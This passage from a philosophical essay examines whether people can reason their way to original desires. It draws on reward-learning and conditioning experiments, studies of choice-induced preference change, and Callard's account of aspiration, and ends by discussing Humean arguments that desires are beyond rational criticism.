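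The rule also helps to explain an effect called blocking. If a tone already leads a rat to expect food, and the experimenter then presents a light with the tone, the rat learns little about the light. When several signals occur together, the rule subtracts their total value from the reward. If the tone already has a value of 1, the difference is 0 and the light gains no value. Burton and Balleine describe an experiment in which blocking occurred even though the first signal had come with water and the pair came with food, or the other way round. The rats seem to have been learning partly about how good the outcome would be, on a scale common to food and water.

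### Two readings of reward learning

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire* (2017), argues that desires can respond to evidence much as beliefs do. On his account, a desire involves a favourable feeling towards its object, and this feeling guides the creature's efforts to get it. If the object turns out worse than expected, the feeling weakens and the desire weakens with it, just as a belief weakens when a prediction based on it fails. When a thirsty rat drinks sugar solution, it learns how good the solution is for a thirsty rat, and its desire changes to match. Railton considers this learning rational in a broad sense, even though the rat does not deliberate.

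Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also rely on the science of reward learning but draw a different conclusion. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), they argue that to desire something intrinsically (their term for having an original desire) is to treat it as a reward in the sense relevant to this learning. People are born with some intrinsic desires and acquire others when new things become associated with what they already want. They think this process causes desires without giving anyone reasons for them, so a new intrinsic desire would not be a response to evidence that its object is worth wanting.

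Both readings are compatible with the rule, because it describes how the value approaches the reward but does not explain what makes something rewarding. Railton treats the reward as information about what is worth pursuing. Sugar solution is good for a thirsty rat, so the rat's valuation becomes more accurate as it approaches the reward. For Arpaly and Schroeder, what counts as a reward depends on what the creature already wants. A rat with different intrinsic desires would have found the solution less rewarding without being mistaken.

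Incentive learning and blocking therefore fit both readings. Burton and Balleine describe another kind of experiment that fits Railton's view slightly better. Experimenters deprive rats of something they need, such as nutrients or sodium, and then give them a new taste together with what they lack, sometimes delivering the missing substance straight to the gut. The rats become more willing to consume the taste and respond to it with more of the mouth movements that go with eating. The taste did come with something the rats needed, so they had a kind of evidence in its favour. Arpaly and Schroeder can still say that association alone explains the change. A better test would pair a thing with something good in a way that provides no evidence about the thing itself.

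### Liking by association

In experiments on evaluative conditioning, psychologists repeatedly present people with something neutral together with something they already like or dislike, and then check whether they feel differently about the neutral thing. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, give the example of an unfamiliar brand of soda and a pleasant picture. People may like the soda more afterwards, although they learned nothing from the picture about how it tastes.

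*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis of research on this effect. According to Walther, Weil and Langer (2011), its results resemble those of a 1992 experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after 20. The reward-learning rule produces a similar curve. With α at 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, the value would be about 0.99 after 20 pairings. But many other processes would also produce a curve that rises and then flattens, so the similarity only weakly supports the rule.

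The soda example fits Arpaly and Schroeder's reading well. Someone who likes the soda more because of the picture has not discovered anything good about it. Railton could reply that things that turn up together with good things are often good themselves, so the experimenter may have exploited a sensible tendency to like them. People also form false beliefs when someone arranges misleading evidence, and those beliefs are still responses to evidence. This reply would be more convincing if people stopped liking the soda once they learned that the experimenter had chosen the picture at random. If they understood this and still liked it just as much, their liking would look much less like a response to evidence.

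Psychologists disagree about whether evaluative conditioning requires conscious thought. *Subliminal influence on preferences?* describes one family of theories in which people acquire preferences only through conscious, deliberate thinking about which things go together, and another in which they can also acquire them automatically.

One experiment bearing on this disagreement suggests that a new liking can outlast the memory of how it arose. In *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, patients saw unfamiliar, neutral faces paired with faces they liked or disliked, and their ratings of the neutral faces shifted accordingly. When later asked which faces had been paired, they were right only 24.4% of the time, not reliably different from the 33.3% expected from guessing. They may still have noticed the pairings at the time. In *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, conditioning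 had some effect on people's reported feelings about chocolate even when they were not very aware of the pairings, but the effect was weaker than when they were more aware.

Even if conscious thought were necessary for the new liking, that would not show that the liking was rational. A person might consciously think that a soda had appeared with a pleasant picture, but this would give her no reason to like the soda. The rats, by contrast, probably did not think about their sugar solution in this way, but their desire for it may have responded to how good it was for them.

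These experiments also provide less direct evidence about desire than the rat experiments, in which the rats worked for what they wanted. People in conditioning experiments often only rate how much they like something, and they might rate a face more favourably without wanting anything new.

### Liking what one has chosen

People may also come to like something because they chose it. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate the items again. If they had first rated the two about equally, they tended to rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower the second time. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes. Someone who has turned down a poster she liked can reduce this discomfort by deciding that it was not so good after all.

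Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's method would show this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana rates two posters seven out of ten, but actually likes the one of a harbour slightly more. Her ratings are not accurate enough to show the difference. When she has to choose, she will probably take the harbour, and if she rates the posters again, she will probably rate the harbour higher. A psychologist could easily conclude that choosing the harbour made her like it more, although she preferred it all along.

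Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students made this choice before the second ranking, and half made it after. The researchers added up how many places the chosen print rose and the rejected print fell from the first ranking to the second. The average was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it. The 1.75 cannot have been an effect of choosing, because those students had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

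The students in that experiment had little chance of receiving the print they picked, so Chen and Risen ran a second one with 100 students who believed they would definitely receive theirs. The averages in this experiment were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their objection. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, though part of the result can be saved. But the objection does not depend on the general proof. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated ten people with completely stable preferences rating 80 items. Across 10,000 runs, the ratings of chosen items still rose on average and those of rejected items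 fell.

Later research suggests that choosing does change preferences, but less than psychologists used to think. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from experiments that accounted for the possibility that choices only reflect existing preferences. They found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analyzed 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40, with no evidence that selective publication explained it.

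A person comparing two posters may change her mind because she notices something she had missed. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and others that rules out this explanation. Participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen showed meaningless strings of letters. They later raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer made the choice. The effect was significant only by a lenient, one-tailed test.

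This result is awkward for Railton, since the participants had learned nothing about the destinations. But they may have thought they had learned something about themselves. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, illustrate this with a shopper who is unsure whether she likes a shampoo. She remembers buying it before, infers that she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. If the participants in Sharot's experiment made a similar inference, they were responding to misleading evidence about their own tastes. The experiment does not clearly support Arpaly and Schroeder either, because it is unclear what reward the participants would have associated with the destinations.

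Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for the same effect in choices about money. They first had people choose between a lottery and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that chance determined whether each person chose or rejected the lottery. Each person then chose between that lottery and a third one, and did this for eight lotteries. The 298 people who had chosen the lotteries the first time picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and the 288 who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. So there was no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more. But people generally want a lottery ticket for the money it might bring, so their desire for it is derived. Choice could still affect what people want for its own sake, especially where their tastes are vague.

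### Learning and reasoning

The experiments give some support to Hume's view that people and animals acquire desires without reasoning. But step 2 is the stronger claim that people cannot come to want something by reasoning, and this doesn't follow from evidence that rats can come to want sugar solution without it.

The experiments also show that a desire can be original without being innate. A thirsty rat may want sugar solution for its own sake but have learned to want it only the day before. An earlier liking probably helped cause this desire, but not in the way the desire-in principle describes, because in reward learning an old desire can help cause a new one that does not serve it.

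Learning of this kind could explain how Ana, who as a child was friendly to her brother only to win praise, came to want closeness with him for its own sake. Her parents' praise may have made his company attractive in much the way that a pleasant picture makes a soda attractive. In that case, she might have become just as attached to him if he had been cruel to her, and Arpaly and Schroeder's reading fits her well. Alternatively, being friendly may have led her to spend time with him and discover that he was kind and funny. She would then probably not have become attached to him if he had been cruel.

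On Railton's reading, Ana learned in this second history that closeness with her brother was worth wanting. Whether this contradicts step 2 depends on what counts as reasoning. If reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises, Ana need not have done any, and the history is consistent with step 2. If it includes any change of attitude that responds to evidence about the attitude's object, reasoning produced an original desire. A Humean can insist on the narrower meaning, but this makes step 3 harder to defend, because Ana's belief that her brother is funny may also have formed without her drawing any conclusions, and that belief is open to rational criticism.

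## Whether a person can acquire a new value rationally

Ana became close to her brother without setting out to, but other people deliberately try to care about something that does not yet matter much to them, sometimes for years. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, calls this aspiration and regards it as a rational way of learning what is valuable. If she is right, people can come to want something for its own sake partly by reasoning, which step 2 of the argument denies.

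### Two students in a music class

Callard's main example is a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to love music. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Brad would be happy to get his grade without finding out what is good about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but not if she has to stay as indifferent to music as she is now. For now, she has to make herself listen to symphonies, and she promises herself chocolate if she keeps going a little longer. If someone asks what she hopes to get out of the class, she cannot give an answer that she finds satisfying.

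Jane already believes that music is valuable, but valuing it takes more than belief. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On this account, someone who values opera believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards these responses as justified. Callard says that she only believes that opera is valuable. Her mother, who values it, might sensibly spend a lot of money travelling to Bayreuth to hear it, but Callard's friends would be baffled if she did the same.

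Jane's reason for doing her listening homework is hard to identify. If she did it only for the grade, she would be no different from Brad. If she did it only for the value of music, she would be claiming a love of music that she does not have. Katsafanas quotes Callard's argument that her reason cannot simply be both, because then she would be a music lover who was, oddly, taking a music appreciation class.

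Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason with two faces. One is what appeals to her now, such as a good grade or her teacher's approval. The other is the value of music, which she will fully grasp only if she becomes a music lover. Callard calls such a reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates something to come.

### Why Callard thinks a present desire is not enough

People often change themselves to serve values they already have. When Callard was a vegetarian, she visited relatives in Hungary and kept refusing the meat they cooked. She decided that a good guest would eat the food and enjoy it, so she tried to change her tastes as well as her habits. A Humean can easily explain this, because her desire to like meat served the hospitality she already valued.

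She thinks her decision to study Classics was different. In her early twenties, she entered a doctoral programme at Berkeley with only a vague idea of what would be fulfilling about the work. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to come to care about ancient texts for their own sake, not acting on values she already had.

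In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, Callard argues that a desire explains why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to strengthen it. On this view, Jane's mild desire to listen to music doesn't explain why she takes the class, since she could satisfy it by listening to a song or two. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, discusses Callard's example of Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with how much she wants to listen to it, whereas Anne aspires to appreciate it more. According to Callard, only Anne has a reason to take a music class, and the strength of her desire to listen cannot explain this, since Sue's is just as strong.

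Callard also denies that a single decision could explain the change. According to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, earlier philosophers who wrote about life-changing choices assumed that a person decides to be changed and the change then takes its own course. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, illustrates Callard's alternative with people who become parents. Before they decide, they imagine having children, try to learn about parenthood and perhaps spend time with other people's children, so the decision is only one part of a longer change.

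A person cannot acquire a value just by concluding that she ought to have it. Callard imagines a feminist who realises that her values commit her to a kind of political activism she does not care about. She has learned that she is not as she ought to be, but this does not make her care about the activism.

In the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal reasons, which are those a person could reach by deliberating soundly from her present motivations. She thinks that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has, so Jane could not arrive at the value of music by working out what her present desires require.

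### The paradox of self-creation

Callard has to answer an argument that nobody can create new values in herself. She adapts it from the philosopher Galen Strawson's 1994 argument against moral responsibility. If a person's new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out their consequences and has created nothing new. If it does not follow from them, it came to her by accident or through outside influence, so the change was not her own doing.

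Suppose a man values his health and learns that he has to run to stay healthy. If he comes to value running as a means to health, he has no new end. Now suppose he used to hate running. Getting over this hatred looks like a deeper change, but he could have given up on his health instead. If he chose running because he cared about his health more than he hated running, his old values settled the choice. If nothing settled it, he chose on a whim, and was lucky if his new values were better.

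One could reply that working out the consequences of an old value may take years of effort, and that the result should count as the person's own creation. Callard answers that the man must also have come to value health at some point, and that the same two possibilities apply to that earlier change. The further back one goes in his life, the less capable he was of creating anything, until one reaches a time before he existed.

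She says the same about Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between looking after his mother and fighting for his country. His values may not have required either option, so the choice could be his own without being arbitrary. But he already cared deeply about both his mother and his country, and choosing between them did not create either value.

Callard's solution starts from two requirements. The standards for judging one self, earlier or later, must depend on the standards for judging the other, and the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self always sets the standard for the later one, as when a promise someone made yesterday binds her today. Callard thinks that in aspiration the later self sets the standard. Jane sees herself as an imperfect version of the music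 lover she hopes to become, and hopes that this person would approve of her efforts.

Callard gives the example of an aspiring music lover who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. Taken alone, the pinching suggests that she does not appreciate the music. It makes sense as a response to the music only because she is learning to listen without pinching herself. Callard thinks the value of music does guide her, but in a beginner's way that we can understand only by reference to the appreciation it is meant to develop into. For this reason, Callard rejects the simpler view that the value guides her directly, with no reference to a later self.

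Callard claims only that Jane's later self provides the standard for judging her present desires and ideas. She allows that those desires and ideas may cause everything Jane does now, so the later self need not cause any of it. This makes Callard's solution easier to accept but weaker against step 2, which is about what produces desires. A Humean could agree with her about the standard and still insist that some earlier desire was needed to produce Jane's love of music.

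People who give up are a further problem for this solution. Callard describes her own career as a classicist as "brief and doomed". She never became the devoted classicist who would have fully understood the value of her efforts, but this hardly makes her years of translation irrational. Callard could reply that the standard was the person she was trying to become, even if she never became that person. But then the standard came from her idea of that person at the time, or from the value of Classics itself, and in either case the later self matters less than her solution suggests.

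### Making a vague end specific

Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), described a less dramatic way of reasoning about ends. They thought people often deliberate about what would count as achieving a vague end, not just about the means to a clear one. Callard gives the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide whether it should be exciting or relaxing before he can plan it.

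Ana could reason about her own end in this way. She wants to be close to her brother, but she may wonder what closeness means for two adults who live apart. If she concludes that it largely means knowing about each other's everyday troubles, she will want to hear about his. She has then reasoned about what closeness is, not just how to achieve it. However, her new desire is derived, like her desire to make the Sunday call. Step 2 is about original desires, so this kind of reasoning does not refute it.

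Specification is a bigger threat when the original end is very vague. Almost any value could be a specification of wanting to live well, so that desire gives little guidance in choosing between a life of music and a life of politics. Someone who reasons her way to one must be relying on something else. A Humean will say that her other desires settle the choice, while someone who rejects step 2 may say that she has discovered something about music or politics.

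Callard thinks that aspiration goes further than specification. Someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to finish his work first may not yet know how he will spend the evening, but he knows why he is working. Callard argues that Jane, by contrast, does not fully know why she is taking her class, so if she buys a bus pass to get there, she does not fully know why she is buying it either.

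### Learning from experience what is worth pursuing

The philosopher Elijah Millgram defends another way of acquiring ends in *Practical Induction* (1997). In ordinary induction, people draw general conclusions from particular observations, and Millgram thinks they can learn what matters in a similar way. Suppose a woman moves to the coast for work, swims in the sea one morning and finds it worth doing. After several more swims, she concludes that swimming there is worthwhile and begins to want to do it for its own sake. On Millgram's view, her pleasure is a sign that swimming is worth pursuing, and need not be her aim. He thinks people need to learn this way because they keep meeting situations that their existing desires have not prepared them for.

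This threatens step 2 more directly than specification does, because the swimmer has not derived her new end from an old one. A Humean might reply that she wanted pleasure all along and has discovered a new means to it. But she may not accept just any equally pleasant activity as a substitute for swimming. The Humean could instead treat her enjoyment as evidence of an earlier desire, as Sinhababu does with Roberta's dismay at the film about textile workers. But such a desire should have shown itself in other ways too, such as by drawing her attention to the sea before her first swim.

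Jane's case is more complicated than the swimmer's because her first experiences of symphonies are mostly boring. If she relied on induction from her own enjoyment, she would drop the class. Instead, she takes her boredom to mean that she cannot yet hear what other people hear. This can be reasonable. Someone who cannot tell two wines apart is poorly placed to judge whether the difference is worth caring about, and the enthusiasm of people who can tell them apart is some evidence that it is. Callard similarly says that some pleasures depend on fine distinctions that a beginner cannot yet make. An aspirant may have to train herself before she can have the experiences from which Millgram's kind of learning would start.

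### The desire to become a music lover

The obvious Humean reply to Callard is that Jane already wants to become someone who loves music. She takes the class because of this desire, and the class leads her to love music. Wolfson makes a similar point about Anne and Sue. They enjoy music equally, but their present motivations differ because Anne is dissatisfied with how much she appreciates music and Sue is not. Wolfson expects Callard to reply that an aspirant wants to want music because of the value of music itself. But Wolfson argues that a person who had no sense at all of that value could hardly act because of it.

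The Humean reply seems to protect the desire-in principle, because Jane had a relevant desire from the start, but it does not protect step 2. Suppose Jane succeeds, and ten years later she has forgotten that she ever wanted to become a music lover. She may love music just as much. She does not love it in order to be a music lover, so her love of music does not serve her earlier desire. It is an original desire, although an earlier desire helped to bring it about. Step 2 follows from the desire-in principle only if a new desire that someone reaches by reasoning from an old one always serves the old one. If Jane reasoned her way to loving music, this assumption is false.

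A Humean can deny that Jane came to value music rationally. Suppose a student who wants to love music takes a pill that makes people love it. She may have reasoned well in deciding to take the pill, but the drug produced her love of music. Perhaps Jane's class worked the same way, only more slowly. Reasoning led her to take the class, but hearing the same symphonies again and again made her love music.

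This may be how people acquire some of their tastes, but Jane's class could work differently. She might learn to notice when a theme returns, begin to enjoy waiting for it, and so find out what to listen for in the next piece. If the music had nothing more in it, she might well have stopped, whereas the pill would have made her love even the dullest music. Her new love therefore depends on what the music is like and on her understanding of it, and she has had to think about both. A Humean can still insist that only drawing conclusions from premises counts as reasoning, but then many ordinary beliefs would not come from reasoning either.

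### Partial understanding and ordinary enjoyment

Wolfson agrees that people come to value new things, but thinks partial understanding and some ordinary enjoyment are enough to explain it. In his version of the example, the music student has already heard something that absorbed her, or that both baffled and intrigued her. She may also have noticed that other people get more out of music than she does. If asked why she is taking the class, she can say she has been curious ever since she heard a certain piece. She has this reason now, and it is a perfectly good one for a beginner. When her enthusiasm fades, she can remind herself of what made her curious.

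Wolfson thinks Callard makes aspiration look mysterious by leaving out this interest. The student in Callard's example believes that music is valuable, hardly enjoys it, and bribes herself to keep listening. Wolfson suggests that if such a person exists, she is probably taking the class because she feels guilty about not appreciating music, which is also a motive she already has. He also points out that it is ordinary not to know exactly what one will get from an experience. Someone who has never eaten liver and onions can decide to try them without a new kind of reason.

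Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his own experience of running. He used to detest it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and facing a challenge, and he tried to make himself enjoy the running too. Over time, it became less gruelling, and he began to notice things about it he had missed, such as the satisfaction of keeping going despite the pain. In the end, he loved running for its own sake. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although his reasons changed.

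Katsafanas also doubts that a reason with two faces is unusual. A skilled athlete wants opponents who could beat him, but he also wants to win. He could get difficulty alone by stuffing rocks in his socks, or victory alone by playing against children. Together, the two aims give him a reason to look for tough but beatable opponents, and nobody finds this puzzling. Katsafanas doesn't think Jane's ignorance sets her apart either, because people often act intentionally without fully understanding their goals. A man who argues with a friend about which of them is at fault knows what he is doing, even if he doesn't notice the jealousy or resentment that is also driving him.

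Callard anticipates some of this. She objects that if each of an aspirant's actions has a separate explanation, such as the chocolate at the end of an opera, then the aspirant never aimed at the change in her values. This is a good objection to explaining Jane's progress by chocolate alone. It is weaker against Katsafanas, who was trying to enjoy running, or Wolfson's student, who wants to understand music better, because both aim at the change and can say something about why.

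The critics therefore have a good case that aspiration does not require a special kind of reason. This also weakens Callard's argument against internal reasons. If Jane is already curious about music, her curiosity gives her an internal reason to take the class, even if she cannot imagine everything she will later find in music. But the criticism gives limited help to a defender of step 2, because Katsafanas came to love running for its own sake through a series of actions, all of which he considers rational. Wolfson, who is more cautious, suggests that philosophers should ask whether people's openness to new things is rational at all.

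### Aspiring to something worthless

In her 2017 article, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and says that aspiration differs from self-cultivation only where there is real progress. According to Wolfson, she also denies that someone who wants to become a mobster can be an aspirant, because there is no value there for him to learn. Wolfson objects that her account of learning needs only a notion of what people value, whether or not they are right to value it.

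Suppose Tom admires the loyalty of a local gang and senses that its members have something he lacks. He finds an older member to learn from and imitates him. Some of what the gang does disgusts him, but he treats this as a weakness and works to overcome it. After a few years, he takes real pride in the gang's way of life and believes he now understands what he had only glimpsed. He may see his progress just as Jane sees hers.

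If the way someone acquires a value is enough to make acquiring it rational, then Tom acquired his value as rationally as Jane acquired hers. Callard can avoid this conclusion by saying that Tom's end is worthless and that he has therefore learned nothing. But this reply assumes that ends can be worthless whatever anyone wants, which most Humeans deny and aspiration alone does not establish. Tom can plausibly be compared to someone who reasons carefully from misleading evidence to a false belief, but this comparison also assumes that there is something for Tom to be wrong about.

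Tom's reasoning may still have a fault that does not depend on what his end is worth. An aspirant who blames every bad experience on her own shortcomings will never find out if she is pursuing something worthless. Jane would make the same mistake if she planned to go on blaming herself no matter how long the symphonies bored her. A more careful aspirant would be prepared to conclude that the pursuit had nothing to offer her. Wolfson says he has sometimes abandoned a project after realising that he did not care about any of it.

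### Where aspiration begins

Wolfson quotes a passage from *Aspiration* in which Callard grants that the early stages of acquiring a value may be "tenuous enough to be immune to rational critique". Aspiration begins as something like a wish or a hope, and people do not usually call someone's hopes for her future self irrational. Later, Callard thinks, it can become appropriate to tell the aspirant to try harder, or to give up because it isn't working.

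Callard makes a related allowance in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, accepting that external factors may explain the earliest stages. For example, a man might become interested in food because he happened to be in Osaka, where the cooking is exceptional. But she argues that his surroundings alone are unlikely to explain how he developed this interest into a passion.

The criticism that Callard thinks becomes appropriate later is also fairly limited. If a friend tells Jane to give up because the class isn't working, the friend is criticising how she is pursuing her goal, which does not imply that she was wrong to want to love music. A Humean can make the same criticism, since Jane wants to love music and is using means that fail. Wolfson adds that by the time such criticism is appropriate, the aspirant's desire may no longer be weak, so those who believe only in internal reasons can explain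 the criticism too.

It is unclear how many of people's values come from aspiration. Callard accepts that many go back to early childhood, when other people were in charge of their upbringing, but she points out that adults also develop passions for food, politics or philosophy long after leaving home. Wolfson suspects that people rarely set out to acquire a value that is independent of the ones they already have. He also notes that many parents say they changed the instant they met their newborn child, which is hard to describe as a rational process. Aspiration seems most likely where appreciating something takes knowledge or skill, as with music. Ana's attachment to her brother, by contrast, started in childhood, and she never had to work at it.

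One clear case of reasoning producing an original desire would refute step 2. However, a Humean could then restrict the argument to ends that reasoning did not produce, and Ana's closeness with her brother may be one of them. Her cousin Marco might come to care about his own brother through aspiration if he had some sense of what other people find in their brothers. But he has no such sense, and nothing he now cares about would lead him to look for one. Something outside him, such as an illness in the family, would have to get him started.

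## Whether a desire with a non-rational origin is beyond criticism

Suppose Ana's childhood left her attached to her brother, and reasoning had no part in it. According to step 3, what reasoning did not produce is not open to rational criticism, so nobody could fault her attachment by the standards of reason. Humeans have two arguments for this, which they often conflate. The first is that people do not reason their way to their original desires. The second is that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false or conflict with reason. Because the second argument depends on what kind of thing a desire is rather than where it came from, if it works at all, it also protects desires that people did reason their way to.

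### What the history of a desire settles

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines a woman who once wanted to turn on taps only to get water. She has so often enjoyed a cool drink after doing so that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. This desire grew out of her desire for water but no longer serves it, so it is now an original desire. Hubin concludes that whether a desire is original or derived depends on how it relates to the person's other attitudes now, not on its history.

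A second woman might start wanting to turn on taps after a blow to the head. If both women want this equally strongly and for no further purpose, it is hard to see why the desire would be irrational in only one of them. The same is true of the music student Jane and someone who took a pill to love music. Jane may have acquired her love of music more rationally, but a critic who thinks music is not worth loving has the same complaint against both.

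Many beliefs also arise without reasoning, yet they can be rationally criticized. When Ana sees a green car, she does not infer that it is green. But if a friend reminds her that she is wearing tinted glasses, and she goes on believing that the car is green without taking them off to check, she is being irrational. A Humean will reply that beliefs are supposed to be true and desires are not. That may be a good reply, but a Humean who makes it is relying on the second argument and has given up the idea that a non-rational origin is enough to protect an attitude from rational criticism.

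Fear is a harder case for the Humean, because it is a passion. A man may be terrified of house spiders although he knows they are harmless. He did not reason his way to this fear, and he may himself call it irrational. Yet his fear is not unreasonable in either of the senses Hume allows, because the spider exists and the man is not mistaken about how to get what he wants.

A Humean could say that people call the fear irrational only because it is unpleasant and does him no good. But the same is true of a passenger's fear in a falling plane, and nobody would call that fear irrational. The obvious difference is that the passenger is in danger. If that explains why his fear isn't irrational, then fear has a standard of its own, which a person's fear can fail to meet however it arose.

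Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim about attitudes. It might still be true of original desires, but only if they differ from fears and perceptual beliefs in some way other than their origin.

### Judgement-sensitive attitudes

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon calls an attitude judgement-sensitive if an ideally rational person would form it whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it if she judged that the right kind of reasons did not support it. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, give belief and intention as examples. A headache is not judgement-sensitive, since even an ideally rational person cannot end one by judging that she has no reason to have it. The definition does not depend on how an attitude arose, so Ana's belief about the car is judgement-sensitive even though she did not infer it.

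Thirst seems more like the headache. A patient who must not drink before an operation may judge that she has no good reason to drink and remain just as thirsty, and nobody thinks a more rational patient would be less thirsty. Hunger is similar. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is a pure, underived desire to eat, which helps to regulate the body's energy. Hunger would regulate energy badly if it vanished whenever someone judged that she had no reason to eat. If Matthen is right, at least one original desire is not judgement-sensitive.

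Scanlon thinks that desires in the ordinary sense involve more than such urges. On his account, when someone wants something, her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to her to be reasons for it. These considerations can still seem like reasons after she has judged that they are not. For example, an ex-smoker may want a cigarette while being sure that she has no good reason to smoke one.

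Copp and Sobel take Scanlon to count desires such as an ex-smoker's craving for a cigarette as judgement-sensitive, which implies that an ideally rational ex-smoker would have no cravings. This seems too demanding. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and she is irrational only if she still believes they are unequal. If a craving is like the way the lines look, the ex-smoker is not irrational for having it.

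Copp and Sobel also doubt that every desire involves seeing something as a reason. A baby can want its mother to cuddle it before it has any idea of what a reason is. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear anything. Scanlon thinks this urge is not a desire in the ordinary sense, because the man sees nothing good about turning on the radios. Copp and Sobel reply that this depends on details the example leaves out. If his arm simply shoots out whenever he passes a radio, he has no desire to turn it on. But if he also thinks about radios, plans how to get to them and objects when someone stands in his way, he wants to turn them on, whether or not he sees any good in it. Hubin's woman could want to turn on taps in the same way.

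Ana's attachment to her brother is different, because she values it. Suppose she learned that he had been stealing from their mother for years, and concluded that closeness with him was worth nothing. We would expect her desire for that closeness to weaken, at least in time. If she still wanted it as much as ever, and kept defending it while insisting that it was worthless, her attitudes would be incoherent. So valuing seems to be judgement-sensitive, even when it began without reasoning.

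But a Humean can accept this. Copp and Sobel suggest that Humeans could accept that every rational person must want her attitudes to fit her beliefs about reasons. They call this requirement "innocuously formal" because it does not require anyone to care about any particular thing. Suppose the woman with the taps sincerely believes that turning them on is a splendid thing to do. Her desire and her judgement then agree, so a critic would have to say that her judgement is wrong.

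### Whether only what is true or false can conflict with reason

Hume argues that because a passion represents nothing, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger is not going against reason.

The claim that passions represent nothing is too strong, since Ana's desire for her brother to be happy is about him. A Humean can fall back on direction of fit. What a person wants, such as that she has some water, can be true or false, but as Copp and Sobel point out, her desire is not defective just because she has no water. (Scanlon would not accept this as the whole story, because he thinks that part of wanting something is that certain considerations seem to be reasons for it, and this appearance can be correct or incorrect.)

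Even with this repair, the argument assumes that reason is concerned only with truth. In *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden says that by "reason" Hume means either the capacity to form beliefs or some part of it. Pigden observes that, on this definition, it more or less follows that being rational does not include having any morally important desires. Someone who thinks that reason also governs choice can reject the definition, so the argument gives her no grounds for changing her view.

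Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), objects that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so there is practical as well as theoretical rationality. Hubin thinks Hume has an initially plausible answer. Hume could agree that people act irrationally but say that the fault always lies in an irrational belief about what their action will achieve. Refuting him would require an example of an irrational action that doesn't depend on an irrational belief.

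Hubin describes a gambler who cares only about maximising her winnings. She knows that the events she is betting on are independent, but bets as if they were not. For instance, after a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, she might pay £6 for a ticket that will be worth £10 if the next toss is tails. She knows that the chance of tails is still one half, so the ticket is worth £5 on average and she can expect to lose £1. Her bet is irrational even though all her beliefs are rational. People sometimes act against what they know, so she need not secretly believe that tails is due. If Hubin is right about her, an action can be contrary to reason even though neither it nor anything else about the agent misrepresents the world.

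Hubin therefore rejects Hume's argument but keeps his conclusion about ends. The gambler's bet is irrational because it is a bad way of getting what she wants, which does not show that wanting to win is irrational. Hubin thinks people can criticise even an original desire for its effects. If someone's desire to watch the late show every night keeps her from things that matter more to her, she may have reason to get rid of it. This could be true of Ana and her television programmes. But Hubin thinks the desire counts in favour of watching for as long as she has it.

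He also thinks that irrational beliefs can make only derived desires irrational, as when someone wants to wear a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes in vampires. This seems wrong. Suppose a man comes to want an online friend to be happy for her own sake, then ignores overwhelming evidence that a swindler invented her. His desire serves no further desire, but it depends on his irrational belief that she exists. A Humean can say that only the belief is at fault, but then he must say the same about the desire to wear the garlic necklace.

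### Coming to see reasons without reasoning

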